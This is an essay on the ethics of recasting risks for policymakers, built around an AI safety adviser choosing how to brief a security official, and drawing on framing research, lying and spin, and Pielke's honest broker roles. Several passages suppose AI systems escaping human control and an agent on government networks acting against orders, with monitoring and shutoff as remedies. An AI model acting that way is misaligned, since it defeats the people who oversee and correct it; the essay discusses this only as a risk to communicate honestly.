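# Recasting a risk in the listener's terms: when expert policy advice stays honest

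## Recasting a risk for a listener

Officials who deal with a risk usually depend on people who understand it better than they do, and who seldom talk to them as they would to colleagues. A climate scientist visiting a navy talks about flooded bases, and an epidemiologist at a finance ministry talks about lost working days. Recasting, or audience translation, means restating a risk in the concepts, values and duties of a particular listener. Much of it is ordinary courtesy, but some of it misleads the listener about the danger, and sometimes the speaker knows that. The difference is hard to ignore in advice on artificial intelligence (AI), because some advisers have one fear above all others, and many of the officials they advise hold jobs that existed before that fear did.

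### One fear, three briefings

Suppose an adviser has half an hour with a senior security official who has never worked on AI. The adviser's main fear is that a highly capable AI system will escape human control and kill a large share of humanity. People who work on AI safety call such an escape "loss of control", meaning that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. She suspects the official will stop listening when he hears "a large share of humanity", so she considers three other ways to begin.

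- **A.** An AI agent on your networks may act against orders, as a compromised insider would. (An AI agent is a program that carries out long tasks, such as writing and running code, with little supervision.)
- **B.** Hostile groups may use AI to build pathogens or attack networks.
- **C.** A rival that builds stronger AI first will dominate us.

A reasonable person can believe all three, but they are not three versions of one warning.

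A keeps the cause of the adviser's fear, which is the conduct of the AI system itself, with no enemy needed. But it understates the scale. A disobedient program on one ministry's network might disrupt work for a month, while the adviser has in mind the death of much of the human race. The word "compromised" could also mislead the official. A compromised insider often has somebody behind him, such as a foreign service that pays or blackmails him, so the official may leave the meeting looking for the foreign service. The adviser can prevent this by adding that "nobody needs to have hacked it". The two cases then share the feature that matters, an actor with legitimate access whose aims differ from the organisation's.

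B is about misuse, the harm that people do when they use AI as a tool. This is a different risk from the one the adviser fears, because either could exist without the other. The adviser's fear would remain even if every terrorist and hostile government vanished. Solving the control problem completely, so that every system did exactly what its user asked, would not prevent misuse, and it might make the systems more useful to someone who wanted to kill people.

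C changes the cause of the risk to the rival's lead. A rival can dominate others with its AI only if it can steer that AI, so C presupposes the control that the adviser doubts. C also suggests a different remedy, building faster. If she is right about loss of control, haste leaves less time to prevent it, and a country that wins the race with a system it cannot control ends up in the same position as the loser. One respectable argument holds that a careful country should get there first so that it can take the time to be careful. But that argument includes the risk of losing control, which C, as she would deliver it, omits.

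Officials can sort such claims themselves by asking the right questions. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing booklet for US policymakers, Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim list questions for anyone who proposes a policy. One is whether the relevant actor is humans, humans working with AI, or autonomous AI systems. Another is whether the main worry is accident, adversarial misuse or losing control. A involves an autonomous system and losing control, while B involves humans and misuse. C is closer to B than to A, with a government in place of the terrorist.

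### What a frame does

The word for what changes between the openings is "frame". Entman (1993), in *Framing*, an article that tried to settle a loosely used term, wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more ...". The selection promotes up to four things: a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. His example is the cold war frame in American news. Journalists who used it picked out foreign civil wars as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended US support for the other side. A frame need not have all four parts. The adviser's fear and its three recastings can be laid out on the same plan:

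| | Problem | Cause | Moral judgment | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser's fear | AI escapes control and kills a large share of humanity | The system's own conduct | Developers are gambling with everyone's lives | Build no such system until people can control it |
| A | An agent on the network disobeys | The system's own conduct | Whoever gives an agent access must watch it | Narrow permissions, monitoring, a way to shut it off |
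| B | An attack with a pathogen or on a network | Hostile people with a better tool | The attacker is to blame | Keep the tool from hostile groups, strengthen defences |
| C | Foreign domination | A rival's lead | Falling behind is the failure | Build faster, slow the rival down |

Entman adds that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Nobody who uses B denies that AI could escape control, but they never mention it. He also explains that people take in new information through clusters of ideas they already hold, so they can miss even a heavily emphasised point that fits none of them, while a passing remark that fits may stick. This is why advisers recast a risk for a security official by talking about insiders, and also why the official may assume the foreign service is involved even if the adviser never mentions it.

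Researchers distinguish two kinds of frame. Equivalence frames are different wordings of logically identical information. In the standard example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that experts expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between program A, which would save 200 people, and program B, which had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. A second group of 155 chose between program C, under which 400 people would die, and program D, under which there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would.

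C is A in other words, and D is B. Yet 72 percent of the first group took the certain option, against 22 percent of the second. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Their explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 600 does not feel three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of it looks worse than 200 for certain. On the side of losses, 600 deaths do not feel half as bad again as 400, so the gamble looks better than the certain loss. (The full theory also has people weigh probabilities unevenly.)

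Even in this textbook case, a reader who takes "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200 has a good reason to prefer A to C. Brugman (2025) also notes, in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, that a speaker's choice between two equivalent wordings can reveal to the listener which side the speaker is on. The disease is also invented, and Sahn, Stoker and Lerman point out in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions* that political scientists have hardly studied equivalent wordings of actual problems and their possible solutions.

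The other kind, the emphasis frame, stresses some true considerations over others. In Brugman's example, a politician can present homelessness as a wrong done to children or stress the cost of emergency shelters. She and a colleague counted the frames that researchers have tested in political experiments and found that about nine in ten were emphasis frames.

Recasting is nearly always of this second kind. The adviser could offer an equivalence frame by describing a 10 percent chance of catastrophe as a 90 percent chance of avoiding one, but that would not connect the risk with this official's work. To do that, she has to add something (his networks, a pathogen, a rival), and the addition changes her claim. Any one of A, B and C could be true while the other two were false.

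Someone who changes his mind when the same numbers are worded differently will probably see that he has been inconsistent once he is shown the numbers. An official who would spend money after hearing C but not after hearing A has not been inconsistent, because he learns different things from each. To judge whether the adviser was honest and fair with him, we therefore have to ask what he now believes and whether she had grounds for leading him to believe it, as well as whether his choices are consistent.

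### Lying, misleading and spin

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional definition on which a person lies when she tells someone something she believes is false and intends him to believe it. Many claims in this field are forecasts, and an adviser who sincerely overestimates a danger is mistaken but not lying. C could be a lie, though, if the adviser thinks that nobody, including the rival, would be able to control the stronger AI, because then she does not believe that the rival will dominate anyone.

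Misleading with a true statement is a different act. In an example from the same entry, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this paltering. In *The Ethics of Spin*, Manson explains why such answers mislead using the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, so they take a reply to be as relevant and informative as the question requires. Suppose the official asks the adviser what worries her most about these systems, and she says that terrorists could use one to design a pathogen. Her statement is true, but he will wrongly conclude that this is what worries her most.

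Not everyone distinguishes lying from misleading. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, in *Why Leaders Lie* (2011), counts it as lying when someone arranges true facts to imply what he knows to be untrue. The disagreement over the word may matter less than it seems. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, sets out the philosopher Jennifer Saul's argument that lying and misleading can have the same motive and result, that the difference in method has no moral weight, and that careful evasion therefore earns no credit. Seana Shiffrin defends the older view that lying is a distinct wrong, because it debases the practice of telling one another things. Barber sides with Saul on that point but proposes a category wider than lying, communicative dishonesty, which depends on what a speaker expresses, whether she states it or insinuates it. Saul and Barber reach much the same verdict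 on the adviser's reply about the pathogen, which is that the truth of every word is a poor defence.

Spin works on a larger scale than a single answer. Manson imagines a set of crime figures in which assaults have risen by 2 percent, rape and murder have fallen by 2 percent, most crimes have fallen by at least 5 percent and the overall rate is down by 1 percent. The government's press agent uses these figures to claim that the country is winning the war on crime. The opposition's press agent uses the same figures to claim that the streets are not safe and that the government does nothing to stop the rise in violent crime.

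*Making Sense of Spin* (Manson, 2012) identifies the distinctive feature of spin as a gap between the speaker's own interpretation and the one she offers to others, and holds that this sort of spin need not deceive anyone. That definition would cover almost any adviser who leads with something other than her own main worry, regardless of what the listener concludes. Here, "spin" has a narrower meaning, which is presentation that leads the listener to a conclusion that the evidence, as the speaker knows it, does not support. Suppose an adviser whose real fear is loss of control over AI shows an official twenty accurate slides on terrorists and hackers. The slides are spin if she means the official to conclude that AI is safe in the right hands, but not if she presents them under the heading "one of two dangers, and not the one that worries me most".

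An adviser can also deliberately withhold information, which Mearsheimer calls concealment. In his example from before the 2003 Iraq war, two captured Al Qaeda figures separately told American interrogators that Osama bin Laden had considered asking Saddam Hussein for an alliance and decided against it. The Bush administration, which was claiming that bin Laden and Hussein were working together, kept this from the public. An adviser who delivers A and stops has left out the scale of what she fears. This is concealment if she planned it, but not if the half hour simply ran out.

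Mearsheimer suspects that people forgive spin and concealment more readily than lies because listeners can defend themselves by asking questions, doing their own research or hearing from the other side. But he admits that listeners may not know what to ask. An official who is new to AI is badly placed to know, because he would need to have already heard of loss of control to wonder why the expert never mentioned it.

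Whether a recasting is honest depends on the adviser's account of the danger, not on how open she is about herself. She may disclose who pays her and what law she wants, yet describe the wrong risk and leave the official preparing for the wrong event. She may also describe the risk exactly as she sees it while keeping quiet about her funders. Knowing her motives helps the official guess where she might have distorted the story, but disclosure cannot replace an accurate account of the danger.

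### Who briefs whom

Officials hear about AI from company staff, academics, think tanks, campaigners and their own government's technical people. The booklet by Reddie and his colleagues is part of a joint project between the Federation of American Scientists, which is a think tank, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI. It recommends that government build its own capacity to evaluate AI systems and interpret technical claims, since otherwise policy comes to depend on outsiders. Until that happens, policy will depend a good deal on how those outsiders word their advice.

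The listeners are also a mixed group. Some security officials protect classified networks and watch for staff who might betray them. Others try to keep dangerous weapons from terrorists and hostile states, or assess what rival powers can do and plan for it. A, B and C each fall to one of these groups, which already has people and a budget for something similar. The adviser's own fear doesn't belong so clearly to any of them. The booklet uses a common national security rule of thumb that risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence, where "threat" means who acts and why. Its examples of actors range from governments to terrorist groups. A system that acts on nobody's behalf doesn't fit neatly among them, although the booklet warns elsewhere that very capable AI may not be controllable. So even an adviser with no wish to deceive anyone feels a strong pull towards B and C.

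### Five positions

People disagree about what the expert owes the official. Defenders of deliberate framing want experts to present a subject in whatever true terms make it relevant to the audience. UCSF's *Has Science Been Framed?* (2007) describes a 2007 article in which Matthew Nisbet and Chris Mooney urged scientists to do this. Roger Pielke's "honest broker" is an adviser who clarifies or widens the range of policy options, and by that standard the concern is whether the expert has quietly narrowed the official's choices. One position in the ethics of science communication is that frames are acceptable provided the listener can backtrack from the framed claim to the less disputed facts and see what the frame added. Some AI safety advocates think the expert should simply tell the official her main fear, however strange it sounds to him. Scholars of securitization, the presentation of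 an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures, warn that the language of security can change the problem and its remedies even when every sentence is true.

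## The case for deliberate framing

An adviser with half an hour has to leave almost everything out. Defenders of deliberate framing argue that if she doesn't choose what to omit, she will fall back on habit, or the official will get his picture of the subject from someone who disagrees with her.

The case for deliberate framing became famous through an April 2007 article in *Science* by Nisbet, who studied communication at American University, and Mooney, a journalist who covered the politics of science. MindBlog's *Framing science* (2007) reproduces the article in full.

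### Why more facts may not help

Nisbet and Mooney argued against a belief they found common among scientists, that public disputes over science would die down if laypeople understood the technical details. They think few citizens have the knowledge or motivation to weigh competing arguments. Most instead choose news outlets that share their political and religious values and accept the claims that fit those values.

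Their main evidence comes from climate change. Over successive reports, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for the United Nations, had grown more confident that human emissions were warming the planet. If science alone drove opinion, public confidence should have grown too. But in a Pew survey that January, only 23 percent of college-educated Republicans attributed global warming to human activity, against 75 percent of Democrats. The figures suggest that education alone doesn't persuade people to accept the scientists' view. They don't establish that frames caused the gap, because the two parties differ in many other ways.

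Nisbet and Mooney think frames strongly influenced the climate debate. Opponents of climate policy had stressed scientific uncertainty and economic cost. Environmentalists had responded by warning of catastrophe, pointing to hurricanes and polar bears on shrinking ice, and were accused of alarmism. Nisbet and Mooney saw more promise in the evangelical leaders who treated climate change as a question of religious morality, and in the business pages that described the money to be made from clean technology.

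Their other two cases follow the same pattern. Biologists had answered the campaign for "intelligent design", the claim that a designer shaped life, with technical rebuttals that much of the public probably ignored. Nisbet and Mooney suggested talking instead about misused taxes, the harm to communities caught up in the fight, and evolution as a foundation for medical advances. On embryonic stem cells, patient advocates had talked about hope for millions of Americans and economic competitiveness. Nisbet and Mooney credit these messages with helping to raise support for public funding between 2001 and 2005, although opponents kept accusing researchers of "playing God".

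They concluded that scientists defending science in public should often avoid emphasising the technical details, and they expected some readers to find this Orwellian. Near the start of the article, they also said that scientists must frame "without misrepresenting scientific information", but they never explained what would count as misrepresenting it. Much of the quarrel that followed was about that question.

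Nisbet makes the argument about opponents most fully in a Big Think post, *What the Discovery Institute Understood about Framing*. The Discovery Institute had presented intelligent design as a sensible compromise between atheistic evolution and biblical doctrine. This appealed to people who knew little about the science and felt that pupils should hear both sides. Scientists assumed the facts would persuade people by themselves and were slow to respond. If scientists don't offer simple interpretations that stay true to the science, Nisbet wrote, "someone else will" offer different ones. Similarly, if the adviser spends her half hour on how engineers train an AI system, the official may remember only the next visitor's story about a foreign rival.

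### "Spin", and the reply

Many scientists disliked the article. The biochemist Larry Moran went through it paragraph by paragraph on his blog, Sandwalk. He argued that scientists have a duty to report the consensus in their field and, where no consensus exists, to reveal any legitimate controversy. He wrote that hiding such a controversy for political gain is unethical. He also rejected the economic argument for evolution as probably untrue and a cop-out, arguing that no respectable scientist would tell people to accept evolution because it will make America more prosperous.

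That last point slightly misreads Nisbet and Mooney, who were describing what a community loses by fighting over evolution, not promising national prosperity. But Moran's complaint still holds. The harm done by a fight is no evidence that evolution happened, and a school board could avoid that harm just as well by giving in to the creationists. People who act on a reason other than the scientist's own may bring about an outcome the scientist never wanted.

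Later that year Nisbet helped Moran's case by explaining framing with six successful examples from politics. They included "death tax", the Republican name for the estate tax, Greenpeace's "frankenfood", and "teach the controversy", the slogan of the anti-evolutionists. Moran copied the list in Sandwalk's *What Is Framing?* (2007) and rejected the examples as deceptive spin. Nisbet explained that interest groups had devised several of the most effective messages, and that those messages had reached key audiences better than many of the scientists' own efforts. That explained why he thought the examples were effective, but didn't address Moran's objection that they were dishonest.

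Nisbet and Mooney made a better case in their reply to four letters in *Science*, which Nisbet posted on Big Think. One letter writer, who ran research communications at Ohio State University, had called their advice misleading. They answered that he was assuming ordinary scientific communication is free of framing, when scientists who write grant proposals or testify as experts already stress some technical details over others. They also cited the biologist E. O. Wilson, whose book *The Creation* presents care for the environment as a personal and moral duty as well as a scientific matter. Wilson started a discussion among religious readers who might otherwise never open a popular science book, and his appeal doesn't require misrepresenting the biology.

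Perhaps the best example in the dispute came from a doctor who commented on Moran's blog. When a woman arrives with a new diagnosis of breast cancer, he has 15 to 30 minutes to turn decades of research into an explanation she can use to choose between treatments. He has to leave things out, but simply telling her what to do seems worse to him. Moran had already conceded to another commenter that perhaps nobody can avoid bias altogether. He objected to deliberate bias, which he thought Nisbet and Mooney were recommending.

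The doctor's case suggests that Moran drew the line in the wrong place. The doctor selects deliberately, and his patient understands her situation better because of it. The line should depend on the purpose of the selection. The doctor picks out what she needs for her decision, while the inventor of "death tax" picked out what would turn people against a tax. Nisbet and Mooney blurred this difference when they wrote that scientists choose details to maximise "persuasion and understanding", as though the two always went together. The science writer Carl Zimmer, who agreed with them up to a point, objected on the day their article came out that they tell scientists to frame, "but for what?" (*Scientists Armed With Frames*, 2007).

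### Nisbet's limits

Nisbet later decided that the article needed ethical guidelines. In a draft chapter excerpted in Big Think's *The Ethics of Framing Science*, he gave scientists and journalists four duties. They should prefer dialogue to one-way messages, and they should state the values behind a policy they favour, because science rarely points to a single policy. They must respect uncertainty and avoid hyperbole, and they must not use framing to attack a social group or win elections. In a later version, Breakthrough Institute's *America's Honest Brokers* (2013), he added a warning against false balance and held advocates of a single policy to the same standard of accuracy as advisers who set out several.

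His model case is a booklet on evolution that the US National Academies revised in 2008. The committee expected court rulings and the separation of church and state to be the most convincing argument for keeping creationism out of science classes, but in focus groups and a national survey, people responded better to evolution as a basis for medicine and agriculture, and to the assurance that it is compatible with religious faith. So the committee built the booklet around those two themes, with a picture of airline passengers in SARS masks near the front and statements from religious scientists. The committee used its research to choose among things the Academies already believed, and the booklet still opened with the evidence for evolution.

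Nisbet criticized his own side more harshly. He thought the biologist Richard Dawkins was free to attack religion as a critic, but wrong to use his authority as a scientist to claim that science undermines respect for believers. Although a book by Mooney had done much to popularize the phrase Republican "war on science," Nisbet called it inaccurate because both parties in Congress broadly supported research funding.

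These limits apply only loosely to the AI adviser. Nisbet worries about experts who exaggerate, whereas the adviser plans to make her fear sound smaller and more familiar than it is. A generous reading of "accuracy" would cover that, but none of his cases involves an expert who understates a danger, or who tells the truth about a less important one.

### Honest and effective

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the adviser's difficulty in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, and critics quoted part of his answer against him for years. His full answer began with the scientist's promise to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But scientists are also human beings, he said, who would like to reduce the risk of a disastrous change in the climate, and for that they need broad public support and therefore a lot of media coverage.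 "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, along with simplified, dramatic statements and little mention of doubts. He said that no formula can solve this "double ethical bind" and that each scientist has to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both."

In an article for the American Physical Society's newspaper, Schneider (1996) complained that critics nearly always dropped the last sentence and the phrase "double ethical bind". Julian Simon, who attacked environmentalists as doomsayers, had gone further and claimed Schneider had said that scientists "should consider stretching the truth", words he never used. Schneider explained that he had been deploring soundbites, which leave no time for caveats or the full range of threats.

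That is a fair reading of the whole passage, but the passage is still awkward. Anyone who has to balance honesty against effectiveness seems to have permission to give up some honesty, and hoping they won't need to is a weak rule.

Schneider's solution is more useful than his famous statement. He advised scientists to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to write at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who wanted the caveats could find them. He also urged them to tell audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, while "what to do" is a choice about values. Writing at several lengths won't help an official who reads only the short version, because he will go on believing whatever it led him to believe. But he will hear the uncertainty during the meeting if the metaphor conveys it. The adviser also has more time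 than Schneider had on television, and half an hour is plenty for a caveat.

### From "some frame" to "this frame"

The philosopher Desmond (2023) argues in *The ethics of expert communication* that framing is unavoidable. A scientist who wanted to avoid it would have to read out, line by line, the hundreds or thousands of papers on the subject, and somebody would still have to decide which papers were relevant. Desmond nevertheless insists on a difference between honest and dishonest framing.

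He is right to insist on this, because it does not follow from some frame being unavoidable that this frame is permissible. The cancer doctor has to choose which survival figures to present, but he must not choose them to steer his patient towards the operation that earns his hospital the most. Likewise, the argument about opponents gives experts a good reason to speak in terms people can follow, but it does not justify misleading people because the other side does.

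If every presentation leaves things out, it does at least follow that an omission alone is not enough to condemn one. The critic has to name what was left out and explain why it matters to the listener.

For Desmond, framing becomes a problem when it undermines the listener's capacity to make an informed decision about his own goals. Persuasion respects that capacity, while manipulation tries to control the decision, for instance by withholding crucial information. He also describes paternalistic communication, in which the expert withholds something for the listener's good because she doubts he would interpret it correctly. The AI adviser comes close to this when she leaves out "a large share of humanity" for fear that the official will stop listening.

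Desmond's example is a fire at a packed rock concert, where announcing the fire could start a stampede. If the organisers ask people to leave and to trust them because there is no time to explain, he thinks this could still count as persuasion. If they invent a medical emergency in the band, it is manipulation, even if they mean well. Now suppose the singer really is ill and the organisers mention only that. Their announcement is true, but people who don't know about the fire will stop to collect their coats.

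In 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen told Congress he was 99 percent sure that greenhouse gases were behind a lasting rise in temperatures. Other climate scientists objected that he had not conveyed the uncertainty in the models. Hansen reasoned that carbon dioxide had risen from 280 parts per million in the nineteenth century to 350, and he found it inconceivable that this had no effect. Whether or not 99 percent was too high, he gave Congress the conclusion he had drawn himself, unlike an adviser who fears loss of control but talks only about terrorists.

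### Which openings pass

A, the disobedient agent on the official's network, passes most easily. In Nisbet and Mooney's best examples, the new frame changes the listener's reason to care but not the hazard. A churchgoer who hears about stewardship and an investor who hears about clean energy are both hearing about the same warming. A likewise keeps the AI system's own conduct as the hazard and places it in the official's building. The word "may" in "may act against orders" also conveys some of the uncertainty that Schneider wanted. A's weakness is that it doesn't convey the scale of the risk. Nisbet's rule against hyperbole doesn't cover this omission, but Desmond's concern for informed decisions does, because an official setting a budget needs to know how bad the worst case is. The adviser could add that she fears the same behaviour in far more capable systems, where it could kill a great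 many people.

The position allows B, the warning about hostile groups, as a warning about misuse, but not as a substitute for the adviser's main fear, because B changes the hazard as well as the reason to care. Even if the two dangers share a remedy, such as limits on who may run the most capable systems, the official, like the school board, would be acting on a reason that isn't the adviser's. He would keep the systems away from terrorists but let his own ministry run them without special precautions.

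C, the claim that a rival "will dominate us", does worst. The word "will" leaves no room for doubt, and this adviser doesn't believe the rival could control its AI, so she would break the condition about misrepresentation by using it. A colleague who expects control to hold could offer C honestly if he changed "will" to "may". He would still need to be candid about the remedy, because building faster is a choice about which risks to accept, and Nisbet wants experts to state the values behind such choices. He might also be outside his own field, since someone who knows how AI systems behave may know very little about how a rival government would respond to a race. Columbia Journalism Review's *Just the Facts, and Opinions Too* (2007) reports that when Nisbet and Mooney took their argument on tour, the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt pointed out that specific policies also need expertise that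 scientists lack, in economics for instance.

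## The honest broker and the open advocate

The AI adviser is afraid, but she probably also has an opinion about what the official should do. She may want a law against building certain systems, or only for his ministry to be careful with the ones it buys. Nisbet could help her phrase that opinion so that the official listens. The political scientist Roger Pielke was interested in a choice she makes before that, between winning the official over to a policy and helping him choose one. In *The Honest Broker*, which more than a thousand later publications cite, Pielke (2007) described four roles that experts can take.

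### Advice about dinner

The opening chapter, *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, describes a visitor looking for somewhere to eat in your town, where you are the local expert. As a pure scientist, you hand him the government's dietary guidelines and take no interest in where he goes. A science arbiter answers his factual questions, like a hotel concierge. An issue advocate steers him to a favourite restaurant. An honest broker tells him about all the restaurants in town so that he can choose one to suit his taste and budget. In a talk reported by The Working Waterfront, a Maine newspaper, Pielke had the advocate recommend McDonald's and wondered whether that person owned stock in the company or had a nephew working there.

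The arbiter and the broker differ only when the visitor asks a poor question. If he asks which lobster places are open, the arbiter just tells him, while the broker also mentions the good Thai restaurant. An official who has never heard of loss of control needs a broker, because someone who doesn't know about a risk won't ask about it.

Pielke derives the roles from two disagreements, one about democracy and one about science. The view of democracy he names after James Madison is that politics is a contest among interest groups, and scientists lend their knowledge to a side as anyone else might. The view he names after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider is that experts should set out clear alternatives so that the public and its representatives can choose. In the linear model of science, people must first agree on the facts, which then lead them to a policy. In the stakeholder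 model, the people who will use the science should influence what scientists study, and nobody should treat such science as free of values.

| | Linear model of science | Stakeholder model of science |
|---|---|---|
| **Madison's democracy** | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| **Schattschneider's democracy** | Science arbiter | Honest broker |

Real advisers don't fit these roles neatly. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and public policy who reviewed Pielke's book for American Scientist (2008), noted his complaint that many scientists become advocates because they believe in the linear model. They campaign for a policy and think it follows from the facts alone.

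### Tornadoes and abortion

The right role for an expert depends on the decision. Pielke imagines fifty people in an auditorium when someone shouts that a tornado is coming. They all want to live, so once they know where the storm is and how soon it will arrive, they hardly need to debate whether to go down to the basement. Then he imagines the same fifty people deciding whether to permit abortion in their community, where no measurement will bring them to agree.

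One chapter earlier, in *Science and decision-making*, he concludes that science can compel action only when people broadly agree on the outcome they want and have little doubt about which actions will produce it. In that case, a pure scientist or an arbiter is enough. Otherwise, an expert who takes part has to be an advocate or a broker. The economist David Pannell similarly wrote that "science can help resolve uncertainty but not conflicting values." In *Tornado politics and abortion politics*, Pannell (2007) named climate change as an issue that scientists often treat as tornado politics when it is closer to abortion politics.

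Hardly anyone wants humanity to die, so loss of control at first looks like a tornado, a threat that people agree they want to avoid. But experts dispute how likely it is and whether slower development, closer monitoring or more research would prevent it. Officials also care about medicine, economic growth and a rival's lead, and they weigh these differently. Because of these disagreements, an adviser has to act as either an advocate or a broker.

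An expert who is convinced that the danger is close may think the emergency has already begun and that a list of policy options is no longer an adequate response. But her conviction doesn't remove the doubts of the official she advises, or settle what he should give up to be safer.

### Stealth issue advocacy

Pielke objects to the stealth issue advocate, who argues for a policy while posing as a pure scientist or an arbiter, but not to advocates as such. In *The Most Important Questions for Scientists to Ask About Advocacy*, his summary of a talk in Leipzig, he called it trivial to ask whether scientists should advocate, because of course they should. He thinks they should ask why, how and with what consequences.

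Pielke's main example is the fight over *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, a 2001 book in which the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg disputed much of environmentalists' pessimism. *Scientific American* ran a series of attacks on it under the title "Science Defends Itself". Pielke thought an accurate title would have described one political perspective defending itself against another, but it would have carried far less authority. Jonathan Adler, who retells the episode in *Devaluing Science* (The New Atlantis, 2007), adds that Lomborg had also presented his case as a neutral look at the data.

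Jasanoff is more sympathetic to Lomborg's critics. One of them, the environmental scientist John Holdren, had said that exposing the book's errors was a scientific duty and not a political act. She thinks he may have been defending careful, collective review of the facts. She has a point, because a scientist who corrects a book's errors is doing an arbiter's job even if he dislikes the author's politics. A charge of stealth advocacy would require evidence that his politics decided which errors he reported, or that he presented a policy preference as a correction.

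Pielke thinks stealth advocacy leads people to argue about data when they disagree about values, so they never discuss the real disagreement. It also leads them to see scientific findings as an extension of the scientist's politics, and then they stop listening to scientists. He compares this to the 2003 Iraq war, when the Bush administration needed certainty to justify a pre-emptive attack, which he says "transformed intelligence into a form of advocacy." The overselling discredited the intelligence agencies and made it harder for the administration to make similar decisions later. An adviser who oversells a story about AI terrorists may likewise find that the official doesn't believe her about anything else.

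Adler also says that stealth advocates move the argument from values people dispute to values they share. In the dispute over embryonic stem cells, researchers talked about cures and their opponents talked about the promise of adult stem cells, although their underlying disagreement was over the moral status of the embryo. Nisbet and Mooney had counted the talk of cures as a success for framing. Pielke thought the appeals to science in this dispute had arguably given "a black eye to the broader scientific enterprise." Both judgments could be right, since a message can raise support for research funding while lowering trust in the researchers.

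An adviser makes the same move when describing loss of control to a security official as a traitor on the network. The official may doubt that AI could ever kill a large share of humanity, but he already agrees that nobody should have a traitor on the network. This can be honest if the adviser is open about advocating, but a stealth advocate does it while claiming only to report the analysis.

In a later post, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke warns that when people say they only want to improve public debate, calling themselves "science communicators" is "a good recipe for stealth issue advocacy" unless they have also thought about their role. Experts in all four roles communicate, so the label leaves the purpose of their communication unclear. Zimmer had questioned Nisbet and Mooney on much the same point. An AI adviser who says she only translates technical findings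 for policymakers runs the same risk. When she chooses whether to describe a threat in terms of an insider, a terrorist or a rival, she influences which remedies they will consider.

Stealth advocacy may be rarer than Pielke fears. Bienzeisler (2025), in *Of Issue Advocates and Honest Brokers*, surveyed 205 American and 174 German scientists who had published on COVID-19 in medical journals. Each read about one of three research findings, for example that the virus had become endemic or that it had not, and rated how important it was to communicate the related policy advice. A stealth advocate for mask mandates should have been keener to publicise the finding that the virus was not endemic. The scientists overwhelmingly did not favour findings in this way. However, only 6 percent of the Americans and 9 percent of the Germans he approached took part, and the findings were imaginary. The participants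 were also mostly researchers, while many AI safety advisers took their jobs to prevent one particular disaster. The American scientists who saw themselves as advocates were especially likely to want science to direct policy, which fits Pielke's account well.

Openness can also damage an adviser's credibility. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, a 2026 study, found that activism made scientists seem moderately less competent and more hypocritical. An adviser who expects to lose standing by admitting that she wants a law has a motive to hide that she wants it.

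### Recasting as a broker and as an advocate

Pielke wrote more about policy options than wording, but his roles have fairly clear consequences for recasting. Suppose the official's ministry plans to let AI agents manage its network. A broker might compare a disobedient agent to an insider because this helps the official see his options. He could keep the agents off the network, let them read files but not change them, monitor them and keep a way to shut them off, or wait until testers have tried to make them disobey. He could also go ahead as planned, and she should tell him what he would gain by it. Then she would explain that the same behaviour in far more capable systems worries her more, and that governments have other options there, from funding research to banning such systems.

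She could mention terrorists and rivals for the same purpose, because a measure that reduces one danger may increase another. Publishing a model's design might help outside researchers learn to control it, but it might also help someone who wants to build a pathogen. But a broker should distrust a frame that leaves the official with fewer options. If she persuades him that the problem is domination by a rival, he will see slowing down as surrender and may never ask what its drawbacks would be.

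An open advocate has more freedom than an honest broker. She can say "I'm here because I want a licensing law" and then lead with the insider comparison because it is most likely to move her listener. She doesn't have to present every alternative to licensing, since he knows what she wants and can ask somebody else.

An advocate who is open about the law she wants must still be truthful about the danger. If she wants licensing because she fears loss of control, she can't give terrorism as her reason. But she could say, "Even if you don't share my main worry, terrorism gives you a reason to want this law," if she believes it.

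The stealth version might look more professional than either. Suppose her organisation tries all three openings on officials, finds that the terrorism one wins the most support for licensing, and publishes it under the heading "threat assessment". Every sentence may be true, but an official reading it will assume the organisation put terrorism first because it considers that threat the most serious, when it chose the opening that persuaded the most people.

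### Whom the adviser works for

An AI safety employee's role depends partly on who pays her. At a laboratory that builds AI, she may be one of the few people who have seen how a system behaved in tests. She can act as an arbiter on those facts, especially if outsiders can check the results. When she advises on what the government should do, she is like a local recommending a restaurant she owns stock in. She will find it hard to include "stop building this" among the options, and the way she frames a risk may serve her employer without her noticing. Framing it around a foreign rival favours help for domestic companies, while framing it around terrorists favours limits on models that anyone can download, which may be her employer's competitors. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Yew and Judge showing that technical claims about AI safety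 can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms. She should therefore normally introduce herself as an advocate when she discusses policy.

Staff at a campaign group are the easiest to recognize as advocates, because the group's name is on their business cards. They can be tempted to leave the campaign off the cover of a report.

Roles vary more at think tanks, where some staff compare policies, others promote one, and the same person may do both in a week. Jess Whittlestone, an AI policy specialist at a British think tank, hopes to be someone who takes extreme risks seriously but has no conflict of interest, according to TIME. That independence is valuable, but an independent adviser can still prefer one policy, so she also has to say whether she is comparing policies or promoting one.

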